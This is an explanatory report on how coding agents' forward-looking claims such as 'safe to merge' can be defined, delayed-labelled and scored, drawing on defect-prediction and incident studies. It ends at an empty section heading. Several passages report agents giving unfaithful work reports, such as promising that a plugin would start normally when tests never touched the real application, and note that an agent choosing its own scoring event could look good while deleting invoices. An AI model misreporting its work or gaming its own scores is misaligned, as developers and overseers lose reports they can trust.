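# Agents' Claims About Future Consequences and How They Can Be Scored Later

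## What is a predictive claim, and why can it be scored only later?

A coding agent is an AI system, built on a large language model, that works on software with little supervision. It reads a project's code, edits files, runs commands and ends with a short written report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers who delegate work to agents rarely follow each step, so the report often becomes their main account of what happened. Much of a typical report describes the past, such as which files changed and which tests ran. But the developer's next decision often depends on a statement about the future, such as "safe to merge" or "this will not break the deployment". These are predictive claims, statements by an agent about what will or will not happen after its action. Developers would like to know how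 far to trust them, and anyone who trains agents would like to reward the good ones, so both need a way to grade claims that cannot be checked when they are made.

### The dropped column

Suppose a company runs a web service that stores its users in a database table. The service no longer needs the table's old Name column because two newer columns hold the first and last names. A developer asks an agent to remove the old column. The agent deletes the code that mentions Name, writes a script that drops the column from the database, and runs the project's tests, which all pass. It then opens a pull request (a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before merging it into the shared code) and reports: "All tests pass. Safe to merge."

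Dropping a column from a database table is a well-known way to cause failures in a running application. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, a guide for engineers who work on the company's code-hosting platform, explains one way this happens. Running processes keep in memory the table layout they loaded when they started. After the column is dropped, that layout still includes it, and the processes can fail until the layout expires or someone restarts them. GitLab therefore spreads the job over three releases. Engineers tell the application to ignore the column in the first, drop the column in the second, and remove the ignore rule in the third. The company expanded its explanation of the ignore step as a corrective action after a production incident, according to GitLab's *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs*.

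The agent can also fall into the trap because of programs it never saw. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026), which uses the same Name column as an example, lists reports, exports, scheduled jobs, scripts and notebooks that may still read the column. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a dependent program a consumer, and calls its failure a silent break when the repository's own tests miss it. The tests in the example start the new code against the new table but don't run the old processes or the finance department's quarterly export, so they can all pass even if both of those fail.

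### Claims about the record and claims about the future

The two sentences in the agent's report need to be checked differently. "All tests pass" is a claim about the record. A reviewer can settle it in a minute by opening the log, confirming that the test command ran on the final version of the code, and reading the result. Later events cannot change the answer.

No log can yet show whether "safe to merge" is true, but a reviewer can check today whether the agent had grounds for saying it. Yang and colleagues separate claims that the work records contradict from claims that go beyond what the records support, and they add that a gap in support does not by itself make a claim false. In one of their cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin, tested its start-up against a stand-in for the real application, and assured the user that the plugin should now start normally. The records showed that the test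 had not touched the real application, but not that the real start-up would hang, which the user learned by trying it.

Each kind of claim can therefore be true while the other is false. If the agent ran the tests and the finance export later fails, its statement about the tests remains true. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, a later failure on cases that the builder never saw does not by itself count against a report about development testing. Conversely, an agent could skip the tests, report that it ran them, and still be right that the column was safe to remove. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) requires an agent that declares its work verified to have run a relevant check after its last edit, even if the patch passes the official tests. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) builds its evaluation around patches that pass every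 test for their own task but contain a defect that developers had to repair in a later pull request.

Some claims that look like predictions are about the present. For example, a thorough enough search could in principle settle the claim "Nothing else reads this column" today. In practice, the search is hard. Microsoft suggests checking query histories, logs and dependency data, but warns that none of them is complete. A job that runs once a quarter, for instance, may not appear in last week's queries. Even a perfect search couldn't establish that nothing will read the column later, because a colleague might next week deploy an old script that nobody was running when the agent looked.

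### The five parts of a scorable claim

Waiting doesn't make a vague claim possible to score. If nobody defined what "safe" excludes, people could still disagree a year later about whether a change was "safe to merge". Commercial tools have the same problem. Greptile's *Anatomy of a Review* describes an AI code reviewer that gives each pull request a confidence score from 0 to 5, based on the issues found, the complexity of the change and its fit with the rest of the code. A 5 means "production ready" and comes with advice to merge. That advice may be useful, but the documentation specifies no event that would prove a 5 wrong and no date by which the event would have to occur.

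Forecasting platforms have already had to solve this problem. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from Metaculus, a site that collects probability forecasts on public questions, includes a test that the site credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The test is whether a genuine clairvoyant, who can see the future, could state definitively whether the event happened. "Safe to merge" fails this test because a clairvoyant who saw everything that happens to the service next month would still have to ask which events count.

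Here is the agent's claim in a form that she could answer:

> If the team merges this pull request as it stands, there is a 95% probability that nobody will revert it within 30 days and that no production incident starting in those 30 days will be attributed to it in the team's incident tracker.

It has five parts.

- The event is a revert (a later change that undoes this one) or a production incident (a failure in the running service that affects users) that the team traces to the change. The agent predicts that neither will happen.
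- The outcome window is 30 days from the merge.
- The source that decides is the code history for reverts and the incident tracker for incidents. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the same advice for forecasting questions in general: decide which event counts, and name the document that would prove it.
- The condition is that the team merges the pull request as it stands. If the reviewer insists on GitLab's three-release procedure instead, the forecast is void. It was neither right nor wrong, because the change it described never happened.
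- The probability is 95%, fixed before the merge, so that the agent cannot improve it once news starts to come in.

Metaculus also asks question writers to consider edge cases beforehand, and the column example has several. The team might revert the change because marketing postponed a launch. An incident might begin on day 29, while the review that finds its cause ends on day 41. A sensible rule would exclude reverts made for unrelated reasons, date an incident by its start, and delay scoring by a few weeks so that reviews can finish. Tracker entries can also be late or name the wrong change as the cause.

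### How the choice of event and window changes the answer

The definitions matter more than they seem to. Suppose the team merges the column removal. On day 12, a developer notices that an internal search page has stopped working and ships a small unplanned fix. No customer notices the problem. On day 41, the quarterly export fails, customers miss their invoices, and the incident review names the dropped column as the cause. Instead of reverting anything, the team adds a new column and fills it from the two newer ones.

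| Event that would count against the agent | Outcome window | "It will not happen" |
|---|---|---|
| Revert, or incident that the team traces to the change | 30 days | True |
| Revert, or incident that the team traces to the change | 90 days | False |
| Unplanned deployment to fix a bug from the change | 30 days | False |
| Revert only | 90 days | True |

The history is the same in every row. Software teams disagree in this way about what counts as the event. DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, keeps two separate measures: the share of deployments that cause failures in production, and the share that are unplanned work to fix bugs. The search page would count only toward the second. Swarmia's *Change failure rate*, a help page from a vendor of engineering metrics, leaves the definition of a failure to each team but suggests counting only what needs an immediate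 remedy, which would again exclude the search page.

A clear definition can still leave out what the asker cares about. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls such a question misaligned. "Revert only" is misaligned for the dropped column. Undoing the code does not bring the deleted data back, so a team in trouble will probably fix the problem with a new change instead of reverting, and the agent would score well on a change that deleted customers' invoices. The agent should therefore not be the one to choose the event. Metaculus similarly lets only its administrators decide how a question came out, never the person who wrote it.

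### Why one outcome settles so little

Suppose the export fails on day 20, inside the window. This doesn't prove that the agent was wrong to put the chance of safety at 95%, because that estimate includes a 5% chance of harm. A single failure would disprove the claim only if the agent had said the export was certain to be safe.

The failure is still evidence about whether the agent's 95% is accurate. Suppose a second agent also gives every change a 95% chance of causing no harm, but 20% of its changes cause harm. A harmful outcome is four times as likely from that agent as from one whose 95% is accurate (0.20 against 0.05). A harmless outcome gives a reviewer almost no help in telling the two agents apart, since they produce it at rates of 80% and 95%.

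What separates them is volume. Over 20 claims at 95%, an accurate agent should see one harmful change on average, and it has roughly a 7.5% chance of seeing three or more. Three failures in 20 should raise an eyebrow and not much else. Over 200 claims the same agent should see about ten, give or take three. Thirty failures in 200 is the same proportion as three in 20, yet it lies more than six standard deviations from what the agent promised, and chance is no longer a serious explanation. (The arithmetic assumes that the changes fail independently. Twenty pull requests that all touch one fragile table give less evidence than their number suggests.)

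A reviewer has to judge predictive claims in bulk, by their calibration and their discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, of the changes that an agent said were 95% likely to be safe, about 95% should prove harmless. Discrimination is the ability to assign higher risk to the changes that turn out worse. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measures discrimination by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful change received a higher risk than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Its measures of calibration include the expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting forecasts into bins by stated probability and averaging the gaps between each bin's average forecast and the observed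 frequency.

An agent can have either property without the other. If 5% of a team's changes cause harm and the agent answers "95% safe" for every change, its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.5. A reviewer with time to inspect ten of 200 pull requests would learn nothing from these answers about which to open. Another agent might answer "60% safe" for every harmless change and "50% safe" for every harmful one. Its numbers are badly off as probabilities, but the reviewer could still find every harmful change by starting with the lowest ones.

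### What training needs from the outcome

Grades like these can also help train the agent, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward actions that received higher rewards. The model being trained is called the policy. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) defines a policy as a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over outputs, so the same request can produce different attempts. One complete attempt is called a rollout. In the running example, a rollout runs from the agent's first look at the code to the words "safe to merge".

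Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for training language models. The policy makes several rollouts of the same task, and each rollout receives a reward. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts of the column task earn 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the three better rollouts each get an advantage of roughly +0.58 and the poor one gets −1.73. The training step then makes the better rollouts more likely and the poor one less likely. A simpler variant in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) leaves out the division, which gives advantages of +0.25 and −0.75. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience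 Replay for GRPO* (2026) drops such groups.

Yang and colleagues recommend scoring an agent's report separately from the work it describes, and it makes sense to score predictive claims separately too. If an agent drops the column, warns of a 40% risk that the export will fail, and the export then fails, the agent has made a harmful change but a fairly good forecast. A single reward for "no incident" would penalize both the change and the warning. The forecast needs its own score, from a formula that compares the stated probability with the outcome.

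When GRPO trains a model on mathematics problems, a program compares each answer with a reference and assigns the reward immediately. For the dropped column, no one can assign a "no incident" grade before day 30. The team will also merge at most one of the four rollouts, so at least three will never have an outcome in the running service.

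## How long does the outcome take to appear, and how reliable is the record of it?

In the dropped-column example, the quarterly export failed on day 41. Until then, even a team that kept careful records would have found no incidents from the change in its tracker. Verification latency is the time between a claim and its label (the recorded outcome, harmful or harmless). Much of what researchers know about it comes from just-in-time defect prediction, a field older than coding agents. As soon as a developer commits a change, its models estimate whether the change will introduce a defect. That is close to the judgement behind "safe to merge", and the outcome takes just as long to appear.

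### How long defects stay hidden

In *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Cabral, Minku and colleagues studied ten open-source GitHub projects, each with at least six years of history. For every change found to have introduced a defect, they counted the days until developers had reported and fixed the defect. The delays ranged from one day to 4,210 days, or about eleven and a half years. The median was below 90 days in four projects, between 97 and 117 days in another four, and 201 and 416.5 days in the remaining two.

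Delays also vary a great deal within a project, as these five show (all figures in days):

| Project | A quarter of the defects surfaced within | Half within | Three quarters within | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 2 | 15 | 139.5 | 2,078 |
| Camel | 2 | 29 | 266 | 3,346 |
| Nova | 20 | 97 | 268 | 2,355 |
| Tomcat | 11 | 201 | 871 | 4,210 |
| Spring-integration | 75 | 416.5 | 1,030 | 3,542 |

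A 30-day outcome window, like the one in the agent's claim about the Name column, would catch more than half of the defects in Brackets but fewer than a quarter of those in Spring-integration. A team therefore needs its own history of delays to estimate what a 30-day window would miss.

The true delays are probably longer than the table suggests, because the data end around the start of 2018. A defect introduced in 2016 and found in 2019 is missing from these figures, and the change that introduced it counts as harmless. But the figures cover defects of every kind. People usually notice a failure that takes a service down sooner than an ordinary bug, so a team that counts only production incidents may have less time to wait.

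### When to call a change harmless

A single bug report can show that a change was harmful, but no event shows that it was harmless. Someone has to decide how long a change must go without trouble before it counts as clean. Cabral and colleagues let the team choose a waiting time, for instance 90 days, and apply this rule:

- If developers trace a defect to the change before day 90, the change gets the label "harmful" at once.
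- If day 90 passes without a defect, the change gets the label "harmless".
- If a defect turns up after that, the label switches to "harmful", and the model trains on the change again with the corrected label.

Sahar, Bangash and colleagues (2022) follow the same procedure in *IRJIT*, a tool that flags new commits that resemble past buggy ones. New commits stay in a queue until someone links a defect to them or the waiting period ends.

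A short wait produces many wrong labels. With a 90-day wait and a median delay near 90 days, about half of the harmful changes first enter the training data as harmless. In Spring-integration it would be well over half. A longer wait gives more accurate labels, but they describe older code. Projects change their developers, architecture and habits, so a pattern that predicted defects last year may no longer do so. Researchers call this concept drift. Cabral and colleagues cite earlier work that found prediction models lost much of their accuracy within a year and recommended training on changes from the past 90 days. They settle on 90 days as a reasonable compromise. In *Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction*, Cabral and Minku add that late labels can worsen the damage from drift, because the model learns about each shift only after the delay.

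The rule also skews the newest data toward harmful changes. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in a month, of which 20 are harmful, and five of those fail before the month ends. At the end of the month, those five are the only changes with labels. Similarly, an incident on day 3 can refute an agent's claim that nothing will go wrong within 30 days, but the claim can't be confirmed until day 30. A running average of the claims already settled will therefore make the agent look worse than it is.

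Cabral and colleagues tested a model that held every harmful label back until day 90, so that harmful and clean labels arrived together. Early in each project, the model also fixed its estimate of how common harmful changes were. It had few harmful examples at that point, became biased towards predicting "clean", and caught fewer harmful changes than most of the alternatives.

### Why ignoring the delay inflates accuracy

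Researchers usually test prediction models on old projects, where they already have all the labels, so they can easily make the mistake of training a model on labels that weren't yet known at the time of the prediction. Suppose a researcher tests a model on changes from March 2015 and trains it on every earlier change, using today's labels. One of the training examples is a change from February 2015 whose defect was discovered in August. Nobody knew about that defect in March, so the model's score on the March changes will be better than any team could have obtained then.

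The February labels may also be unusually helpful, because changes made close together often touch the same files and belong to the same piece of work. The mistake therefore gives the model the labels that a team in March was least likely to have. Sahar and colleagues credit Tan and colleagues with finding that ignoring the delay gives false estimates of performance, and Cabral and colleagues describe those estimates as over-optimistic. For each date, a fair test gives the model only the labels that existed on that date. Similarly, if an agent can consult a record of past failures while its forecasts are being tested, the record has to stop at the day of the forecast.

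### How SZZ traces a fix back to its cause

Once the export has failed, someone still has to connect the failure with a change that the team merged 41 days earlier. In a company, an incident review can do this. Researchers who study tens of thousands of commits usually rely on an algorithm called SZZ, after the initials of its inventors. It remains a common source of training labels, as Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues (2026), in *KG-Commit*, note. Sahar and colleagues describe its steps:

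1. Find a commit that fixes a defect, recognisable because it refers to an issue that the project's tracker marks as fixed.
2. Compare the fixing commit with the version just before it, and collect the lines that the fix changed.
3. Run the version-control system's "blame" command on those lines. For each line, it returns the earlier commit that last wrote it.
4. If that commit is older than the issue report, label it harmful. Every commit that no fix leads back to counts as clean.

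For example, a developer writes a function in January that divides a bill by the number of customers. In March, a user reports that the program crashes when there are no customers. In April, a colleague fixes the line that does the division and mentions the issue number. SZZ starts from the April fix and uses "blame" to trace the faulty line to the January commit. That commit predates the March report, so SZZ correctly labels it "harmful".

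Suppose someone renamed a variable in that line in February. "Blame" then returns the February commit, so SZZ labels the harmless renaming as harmful and treats the January commit as clean. The measured delay is also a month too short. This affects the table above, because Cabral and colleagues used SZZ to identify the harmful changes.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) collects error rates from earlier research on these steps. "Blame" on whole lines found the commit that introduced a given piece of code in 75% to 91% of cases. Changing only the algorithm that compares two versions altered SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of fixes. Up to 15% of bug fixes also contained unrelated edits, which SZZ traces along with the fix itself. The first step is also unreliable, since a third of the bug reports in five projects were misclassified.

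In security research, two reasonable methods can give very different results. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, ran two versions of SZZ on the same fix in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One version stops at the previous revision of each line and the other traces further back, and they returned different commits as the origin of the vulnerability. The paper also compares two automated ways of finding fixes. Both used the same information, but they found only 16 fixes in common, with 113 found only by one method and 145 only by the other.

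SZZ can also miss the cause of a failure because it looks only in the lines that the fix touched. Hesamolhokama and colleagues describe a commit that moves a configuration file to another folder and breaks the build, because a second file, which the commit leaves alone, still refers to the old location. The natural fix is to correct the reference in the second file. "Blame" would then return the commit that first wrote the reference, which was correct at the time, and the move would count as clean. SZZ would do even worse with the dropped column. The team repaired it by adding a new column, and new lines have no earlier author, so SZZ would find no commit to blame and would record the change that left customers without their invoices as harmless. Failures in code that an agent never opened are the ones it is least likely to foresee, and they are also among the most likely to get a wrong label.

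Better tracing helps some uses more than others. Tran and colleagues built 28 datasets from OpenSSL and the Linux kernel with different labelling methods and trained six kinds of model on them. Tracing hand-identified fixes with a version of SZZ designed for vulnerabilities gave the most reliable results for deciding which commits were dangerous and which to inspect first. Finding the dangerous lines within a commit worked best when a cautious automated search identified the fixes and a language model traced them.

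### Changes that are too young to judge

Even with perfect tracing, recent changes have had less time to fail than old ones. Suppose a company wants to know how often its agent's changes cause harm. It has two cohorts of 1,000 merged changes, each with 20 harmful ones. The company has watched the older cohort for 180 days and found 18 of the 20. It has watched the newer cohort for 60 days and found 10.

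A simple count gives 28 harmful changes in 2,000, or 1.4%, although the true rate is 2%. Comparing the cohorts is even more misleading, because the older one shows 1.8% and the newer one 1.0%, which makes the agent look almost twice as safe as before. The same doubt arises in real projects such as Camel, where the observed share of harmful changes fell from around 40% to under 10% over the years. Cabral and colleagues suggest that the software may have matured, or that developers may have found defects faster in the early days.

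Statisticians call a case censored if its observation ended before the event could be seen. The 10 hidden failures in the newer cohort are censored, and so are the 980 changes that will never fail, because on day 60 nobody can tell them apart. If the company knows from its older history what share of harmful changes usually comes to light by a given age, it can divide by that share:

| Cohort | Harmful changes found | Share that has come to light | Estimated total |
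|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 18 | 90% | 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 |
| Newer | 10 | 50% | 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 |
| Both | 28 | | 40 in 2,000, or 2% |

The estimate for the newer cohort is much less certain. If each of its 20 harmful changes has a 50% chance of surfacing by day 60, the count will typically be about two above or below 10, and dividing by 0.5 doubles that error. The method also assumes that failures still take as long to surface as they did before. If better monitoring now exposes 80% of failures within 60 days, 10 visible failures point to a total of 12.5, and the old correction's estimate of 20 overstates the harm by more than half.

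Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, handles censored cases without a borrowed share. Its basic tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the probability S(t) that a case gets past time t without the event:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …, with one factor for each time up to t at which events occur

Here d is the number of events at that time, and n is the number of cases still under observation that have had no event. Suppose that 10 failures in each cohort appeared within 60 days and the other 8 in the older cohort appeared between days 60 and 180. During the first 60 days the company was observing all 2,000 changes, and 20 failed, so 99% did not fail. After that it was observing only the 990 remaining changes in the older cohort, of which 8 failed and 982 did not. Grouping the days gives the same result as using one factor per failure, because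 no change leaves observation within either period. The product is 0.99 × 982/990 = 0.982, so the estimated harm rate within 180 days is 1.8%.

The newer changes therefore count only for as long as the company watched them, and they are not assumed to be harmless after that. The estimate stops at day 180, so getting from 1.8% to 2% requires an assumption about later failures. The 1.8% also assumes that the newer changes will go on to fail at the same rate as the older ones. A claim with a 30-day window needs neither assumption once the window has closed and the incident reviews are done.

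### How measurement choices change the verdict on agents' code

Studies disagree about whether code written by agents lasts longer than human code before someone modifies it, about as long, or less long. Rahman and colleagues use survival analysis to examine this disagreement. They followed 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories, and ran 88 analyses that varied nine measurement choices. They measured modification, which is much broader than harm because developers also change good code to add features, but a study of harm has to make most of the same choices.

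The results take the form of hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.8 means that, at any given moment, a still unmodified line from an agent is 20% less likely to be modified than one from a human. For tools that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the ratio was below 1 in 42 of 44 analyses. For Devin, an agent to which developers hand over whole tasks, it depended on the method:

| How the authors counted Devin's code | Hazard ratio against human code |
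|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 |
| Each block of consecutive lines counts once | 1.56 |
| Each line counts once, without the largest pull request | 1.42 |
| Each line counts once, only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 |

A single pull request explains much of this. It added 36,537 lines, about 42% of all of Devin's code in the data, and developers modified fewer than 5% of them. When every line counts once, this pull request makes Devin's code look durable. The eight-month requirement excludes it, along with 141 others that were too recent. The longer observation made almost no difference, since the ratio for the same reduced set was 1.72 after only five months. Requiring a longer observation period can therefore alter a study's result by changing which pull requests are included.

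The record can also be wrong about which code changed and who wrote it. A method that tracks lines by number counts moved code as modified, and a manual check confirmed only 36% of the modifications it reported. Tracking each line through moves and renames raised this to 99%. Authorship is uncertain because the dataset's labels rely on traces such as account names. In an audit of 325 pull requests attributed to agents, humans had written the substance of about 6%. In a sample of pull requests attributed to humans, 5.5% showed signs of an AI tool.

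The reason for a modification determines whether it counts as evidence of a defect, but it is the hardest thing to attribute. One commit whose message begins with "fix:" only restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic style check. Keyword rules classify it as a defect repair, while two of three language models classified it as an improvement. Across 618 commits labelled by a person, the language models' labels matched that person's about as well as a second person's did, and the keyword rules' labels matched far less well. When Rahman and colleagues applied another team's design to their own data, the hazard ratio for defect repairs in agents' code was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. The two estimates point in opposite directions, though neither differed significantly from 1.

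Lines in one repository tend to change together, since one commit can rewrite hundreds of them. When the lines were treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. After accounting for the grouping of lines by repository, only three did, no more than when the labels were shuffled at random. When Devin's code was compared only with human code from the same repository, none of the 22 found a difference. But only 31 repositories contained both kinds, so this comparison would have reliably detected only a difference of about threefold or more.

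## How often do merged changes cause harm, and how well can that be predicted beforehand?

To interpret "95% safe", a reviewer needs a point of comparison, most obviously the base rate, which is the share of all changes that turn out harmful. Published rates range from about one change in 600 to one in seven, largely because researchers have counted different events.

### What researchers have counted

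*When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,580 pull requests by five coding agents and found at least one reverting commit in 2.66% of them. The rate ranged from 0.7% for OpenAI's Codex to 7.6% for GitHub Copilot. The study also sorted 500 reverting commits by cause. Unintended side effects and overengineering made up 22.3%, code that did the wrong thing 22.1%, poor code quality 17.7% and dependency problems 12.5%.

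Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 26,283 merged pull requests, about 3,000 of them by humans, from public repositories with more than 100 stars. The pull requests dated from December 2024 to July 2025. For each one, Kraishan took the file it changed most and searched the next 90 days of commits to that file for messages that looked like reverts. Such messages followed 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

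Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line of code added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 and classified the commit that later changed or removed it. Overall, agents' lines were about as likely to be changed as human lines (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But the rate of corrective maintenance, which covers bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, was 46% higher for agents' lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. For reverts alone, the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 3.49, so it is unclear whether agents' lines are reverted more or less often than human lines.

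Production incidents are harder to study from outside a company, but two companies have published rates. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 305 of 181,052 diffs in one organisation at Meta, or 0.17%, caused a severe incident. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 5% of production commits at Amazon's streaming service lead to an incident report.

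| Source | Event that counts as harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oukay and colleagues | The pull request contains a reverting commit | 2.66% of agents' pull requests |
| Kraishan | A revert touches the pull request's most-changed file within 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin); humans 11.5% |
| Xia and Miller | A bug fix changes the line within 180 days | 4.0% of agents' lines; 2.7% of human lines |
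| Abreu and colleagues | Experts trace a severe incident to the diff | 0.17% of diffs |
| Kurup and colleagues | An incident report names the commit | About 5% of commits |

### Why the figures disagree

The two revert studies report very different rates for Codex, 0.7% in Kraishan's and 6.1% in Oukay and colleagues'. Yet their samples probably overlap almost entirely, since Kraishan's held 33,596 agent pull requests before he removed the unmerged ones, nearly the same number as the other study's. The rates likely differ because Oukay and colleagues appear to count reverting commits inside a pull request, where an agent or reviewer undoes something before the merge and no user is harmed. Their total also seems to include the roughly 9,600 agent pull requests that nobody merged.

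Kraishan's method measures what happens after the merge, but it can attribute a revert to the wrong change. If an agent adds one line to a frequently edited settings file, and two weeks later a colleague reverts someone else's edit to that file, the agent's pull request counts as reverted. The method also misses repairs that aren't labelled as reverts, such as the new column in the dropped-column example.

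Codex's low revert rate may partly be due to the repositories it worked in. Kraishan drew the human pull requests from 810 repositories, which also contained 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. The revert comparison includes 17,756 pull requests from Codex, so at least 8,000 of those came from repositories with no human pull requests in the sample. If those projects rarely revert anything, Codex looks safer than it is. Kraishan also points out that people choose which agent gets which task. An agent given small, well-specified tasks will have fewer changes reverted.

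Rates per line and rates per pull request can't be converted into each other. If a bug fix changes ten lines of a 5,000-line pull request, the pull request counts as needing a repair, but only 0.2% of its lines do. The 4.0% that Xia and Miller report therefore doesn't mean 4% of agents' pull requests contained a bug.

Even studies that track lines of code differ on bug fixes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, compared agents' code with human code within 215 repositories and found that agents' code was modified no sooner. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the modifications to agents' code and 32.5% of those to human code, a much smaller gap than Xia and Miller's 46%. But Rahman and colleagues measured the share of modifications that were fixes, while Xia and Miller estimated the rate at which lines receive fixes. The studies also cover different periods, as the pull requests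 in *Will It Survive?* date from before August 2025. The 46% estimate also has a wide confidence interval, from 2% to 108%.

Rahman and colleagues also point out that keyword labels can be wrong, because a search for "auth" meant to find security work also matches "Co-authored-by", a line that some agents add to their commits. Projects also vary a great deal. Xia and Miller found that for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review, agents' code needed roughly 6% more maintenance relative to human code, though they did not show that skipping review was the cause.

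Whether the agent's 95% looks accurate depends on the base rate used for comparison. It would match the average commit at Prime Video, overstate the average risk of a severe incident at Meta by a factor of about thirty, and understate the risk by nearly two thirds against Devin's revert rate. A team should therefore take its base rate from its own past changes, using the same event and outcome window as the claim.

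### When one change builds on another

Harmful changes can also come in clusters, which an average doesn't show. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request came in a new conversation, but the agent started from the code it had left after the previous request. It submitted its work when it believed the request was done. Hidden tests then checked the new behaviour and everything that should still have worked, but the agent never saw the results.

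On average, the agents ended 51% of chains with every hidden test passing. They completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests. Cuadron and Gupta had language models sort the failures by cause. For every agent, the most common first failure in a chain was a regression, meaning the agent broke something that had worked before. Regressions made up 44% of first failures, or 48% after a second model re-ran the unclear cases. The labels are rough (in an earlier round, two models chose the same label only 55% of the time), and some failures came from tests that required more than the request did.

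Most of the behaviour that broke was code the agent itself had written earlier. In one chain, GPT-5.6 received a request to change some decorators, which are wrappers that add behaviour to a function. The agent searched the project's history for anything it had to preserve, saw that the latest commit had just introduced the decorators, and concluded that it was free to redesign them. The agent had made that commit itself to fulfil request 8, and two of the tests for request 8 then failed.

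An unnoticed mistake also made the next request more likely to fail. Some of this was because harder requests tend to follow one another, so Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models attempt the same requests from the developers' correct code:

| Model | Next request failed after an unnoticed mistake | Same request failed on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
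| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |

For Fable 5 the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers told an agent only that verification had failed, it repaired 29% to 45% of its mistakes in one round, and the next request then failed about as rarely as on verified code. A forecast for an agent's tenth change in a row should therefore depend on whether anybody checked the first nine. However, these failures were on hidden tests in mostly small projects, so they don't show how often changes cause production incidents.

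### Meta's Diff Risk Score

A team also needs a model that ranks changes by risk, because a base rate doesn't identify which ones deserve a closer look. Abreu and colleagues describe Meta's Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a diff is to cause a severe incident. Meta first used the score during code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when the company had previously stopped most changes from landing. The score allowed Meta to hold back only the riskiest changes.

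The version in production at the time was a logistic regression on about a dozen features, including the number of files in the diff, the author's experience and whether the same files had been involved in earlier incidents. It didn't use the code itself, so a diff that only added comments could get a high risk score because somebody had once caused an incident in that file. Abreu and colleagues therefore trained language models on each diff's title, test plan and code changes, followed by a 1 if the diff had caused an incident and a 0 if it hadn't. The risk score for a new diff is the probability the model assigns to "1". The labels came from Meta's incident reviews, in which experts identify the cause, so they avoid much of the error in automatic tracing with SZZ.

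The researchers trained the models on older diffs and tested them on those from July to early October 2023. The table shows what share of the 305 incidents each model would have caught:

| Share of diffs flagged | Logistic regression | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The best model ranks diffs by risk far better than chance (flagging a random 10% of diffs would catch about 10% of incidents). But incidents are so rare that nearly all the diffs it flags are false alarms. Of the roughly 18,100 diffs in the riskiest 10%, 129 caused an incident, or about one in 140.

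In the later paper *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain the score with an example in which the model flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The example illustrates how Meta tunes the model, and they give no test data for it. If a model achieved these rates on the 2023 diffs, about one in 100 flagged diffs would cause an incident.

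The language model's raw score also can't be read as a probability. Because incidents are so rare, Abreu and colleagues trained it on a mix with one harmful diff for every five harmless ones. A model that learned this mix accurately would give an average diff a risk of about 17%, when the true figure is 0.17%. This doesn't affect the ranking, which is all a freeze needs, but anyone who wanted calibrated forecasts would have to correct the scores first.

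Meta reports in an engineering post that during a partner event in 2024, its developers landed more than 10,000 changes that a code freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". The post gives no incident count.

### RADAR, gate by gate

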